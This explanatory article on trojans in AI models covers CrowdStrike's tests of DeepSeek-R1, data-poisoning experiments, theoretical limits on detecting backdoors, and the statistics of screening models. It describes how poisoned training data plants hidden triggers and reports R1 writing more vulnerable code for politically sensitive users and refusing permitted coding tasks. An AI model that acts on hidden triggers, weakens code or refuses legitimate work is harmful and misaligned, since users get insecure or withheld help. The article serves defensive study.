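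CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks, each five times under each of 121 versions of its general instructions. The versions differed only in details that should not affect the code, such as who the code was for. Without such details, 19 percent of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2 percent, or 68 of 250 answers. At the lower rate, it would be about 48.

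With so many versions, a difference of 20 answers in one could be partly due to chance. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant differences for several subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Another language model graded the code. It identified vulnerable answers with 91 percent accuracy in a sample that a person also graded.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. Its visible reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or online service, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

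None of this shows that anyone planted a trojan. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause, and considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow Chinese political rules may have taught it to associate these groups with negative traits, which then affected the code it writes. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also discusses the case as a possible side effect of training.

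This behaviour would be hard to find with a detector built for the test collections. TrojAI's language models had to respond to their triggers more than 95 percent of the time, whereas the Tibet instruction raised the rate of vulnerable code by about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike found the effect by guessing which subjects might matter and comparing thousands of answers. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 largely behaved the same way, often more strongly. This suggests that trigger-like behaviour that nobody is known to have planted may also survive compression.

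A hidden trigger can also come from training data that seems harmless when tested separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in experiments with small models in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, none of which contained German. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, never answered in German. But a copy trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists for other users answered in German for 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

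Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the first dataset, so the model learns to associate the German with continuing lists, and the effect does not carry over to ordinary questions. The added lists involve the same task without the German influence, so only the name can explain the German.

The same thing happened in a classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all 7. The patch made the classifier read other digits as 7 in 9.8 percent of cases. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5 percent.

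With 30,000 number lists in total, the trojan was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were. Someone who tested the poisoned data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly approve it, which is a reason to screen the finished model even if every dataset has passed a check. The result also complicates the use of poisoning rates in test collections, because a higher rate does not always make a stronger trojan.

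### What theory says about detection

Some trojans may be impossible to find by inspecting a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant in some kinds of model trojans that no efficient test can detect.

Because of this result, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an easier task, in which the defender receives a model and one input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker starts with a function f that answers yes or no. A trigger x* is then drawn at random, and the attacker replaces f with f*, which gives a different answer on x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

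The defender can draw random inputs, see the model's answers, and use them to predict what the original function would have said about the suspicious input. If the prediction differs from the model's actual answer, the input is probably the trigger. This works if two things hold:

- The sample is large enough for a good prediction. With about m examples, the chance of a wrong prediction is at most d/m. Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how varied the possible functions are. It is the largest number of inputs for which every pattern of yes and no answers is possible.
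- The sample is small enough to avoid inputs on which the attacker changed the answer. The chance of including one is at most about m · ε.

If d is 100, m is 10,000 and the attacker changed one answer in a million, each of these risks is at most about 1 percent. The defender can repeat the procedure with new samples and take a majority vote. If the attacker had instead changed one answer in 100, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 changed answers, and a sample small enough to avoid them would be too small for a good prediction. Detection is therefore reliable only when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

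The proof depends on the trigger being chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would pick an input on which the prediction was likely to fail. Defence can also take too much computing time. Christiano and colleagues prove that defence is practical for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently, and for some others. Under cryptographic assumptions, defence is impractical for the class of all logic circuits of moderate size. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so the theorem gives no general guarantee for them.

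*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) later strengthened these limits by describing trojans that remain undetectable however much computing power the detector has. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrowed them by proving that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data can't hide the rule for what counts as a trigger in this way.

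Kaneko argues that training a trojaned model already amounts to learning the rule for which inputs are triggers from examples. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 labelled examples to train a model that responds to triggers and ignores other inputs. A defender with 1,000 such examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no trojan both worked well for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

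Kaneko's proof doesn't help a buyer much. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and it is about reconstructing the rule rather than detecting a trojan. It also doesn't cover a seller who sets the model's weights directly, which is possible. TrojAI's image rounds contain only trojans that the evaluators planted by marking and relabelling training images, so good scores on them don't show whether a detector can find trojans built to be undetectable.

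A defender may be able to avoid the problem by removing trojans without looking for them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove that this is sometimes possible, even when the trojans are undetectable and the defender can't see the weights. Their method depends on the correct answers having a suitable mathematical structure, which the attacker can't change.

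### Screening when trojans are rare

Even a good detector for ordinary trojans produces mostly false alarms if few models are trojaned. Suppose a company screens 10,000 models, of which 10 have a trojan. Its detector flags 95 percent of trojaned models and 5 percent of clean ones. It will flag 9 or 10 trojaned models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the flagged models have a trojan. If one analyst needs a working day to check each flagged model, checking them all will take about two years.

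In general, if π is the share of models that are trojaned, s the share of trojaned models that the detector flags, and f the share of clean models it flags, then

share of flagged models that are trojaned = π · s / (π · s + (1 − π) · f)

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| Trojaned models among 10,000 | Models flagged | Flagged models that are trojaned | Cleared models that are trojaned |
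|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 509 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 590 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 95% | 5% |

The last row resembles TrojAI's test sets, in which about half the models are trojaned. If 95 percent of the models a detector flags there are trojaned, fewer than 2 percent of those it flags in the first row would be. Nobody knows what share of the models in circulation are trojaned.

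If one model in 1,000 is trojaned, half of the detector's flags will be correct only if it flags no more than about one clean model in 1,050. Showing that a detector is this reliable would take more than 3,000 clean test models with no false alarms. TrojAI's text round of April 2021 had 240 clean test models, more than most rounds. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false-alarm rate of 1.2 percent, or about 120 false alarms among the company's 9,990 clean models.

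The AUROC does not reveal the problem because it compares one trojaned model with one clean one, however many of each there are. It can be converted into a more useful number:

average number of clean models ranked above a trojaned one = (1 − AUROC) × number of clean models

A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would, on average, rank about 1,000 of the company's clean models as more suspicious than a given trojaned one. The winning detector in the 2022 challenge had an AUROC of 0.9998, which would reduce that number to two. Screening would be practical if a detector scored that high on models from outside the challenge.

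Two detectors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose the first ranks nine of the ten trojaned models above every clean one and the tenth below every clean one. The second ranks 999 clean models above all ten trojaned ones and the remaining clean models below them. Both have an AUROC of 0.90. If the company checked the most suspicious models first, it would find nine trojans in nine checks with the first detector, but with the second it would check 999 clean models before reaching a trojaned one.

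A detector's probabilities need adjusting too. If a team calibrated its detector on a set that was half trojaned, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in that set. If only one in 1,000 models is trojaned, multiplying those odds by 1/999 gives a probability of about 0.9 percent. A score of 0.95, the highest that some TrojAI teams allowed, would become about 1.9 percent.

Adjusting the probabilities is not enough if real models score differently from the test models. Suppose the scores of clean test models follow a normal distribution, and the company sets its cut-off so that 5 percent exceed it. If clean models from other sources score half a standard deviation higher, 12.6 percent will exceed the cut-off, and false alarms will rise from about 500 to about 1,260. If trojaned models shift by the same amount, the AUROC will not change. Shifts can be much larger, as they probably were in TrojAI's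 round 13.

A clean verdict also changes little for someone with a single model. Before the scan, a model chosen at random from the 10,000 has a 99.9 percent chance of being clean. If the detector labels it clean, the chance rises to 99.995 percent. The risk of a trojan falls to about a nineteenth of what it was, which matters to a company that uses thousands of models.

This reduction also assumes that the detector catches 95 percent of the trojans attackers use. If attackers designed their trojans to avoid it and it caught only 20 percent, eight of the ten trojaned models would pass. The risk that a cleared model was trojaned would then be 0.08 percent, only slightly below the 0.1 percent before the scan.

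### Screening as one of several safeguards

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations combine several safeguards, because none is enough alone. They list careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on its inputs, ordinary computer security, and monitoring of its behaviour in use. They also recommend that a specialist team or certification body test models before critical systems rely on them.

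Checking where models came from can make screening much more efficient. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 models have doubtful origins, and these include nine of the ten trojaned models. Scanning only those 1,000 would flag about 58 models, eight or nine of them trojaned. The company would find nearly as many trojans as before with about a ninth of the work, but it would miss any trojan in a model whose origin seemed safe.

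A second detector could check the 509 models flagged by the first. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave about 34 models flagged, nine of them trojaned. The two would probably share some mistakes, since TrojAI's evaluators found clean models that at least half of the teams misclassified. Different methods can still complement each other. In two TrojAI rounds, Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from several teams gave better predictions than combining those of any one team, though the benefit was less consistent on the holdout models.

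Input filters and monitoring are useful because they can work after a scan has missed a trojan. They also apply to models that change after the scan, for instance through further training. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the environment where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company using DeepSeek-R1 would therefore test it with its own instructions, including any mention of the company's customers or location.

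NIST warns that a leaderboard score applies only to its own dataset, so a buyer should also run the detector on trusted models of the same kind as the suspicious one. If the detector flags none of 60 such models, its false-alarm rate for that kind is probably below 5 percent. To estimate how many trojans it misses, the buyer would have to plant some, and the estimate would apply only to similar trojans.

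For many current models, even this limited check is impractical. TrojAI's largest models had 9 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion, and few buyers could train dozens of comparable models. Reese and colleagues note that the program also did not cover larger models, models that reason step by step, AI agents, or models for speech and audio.
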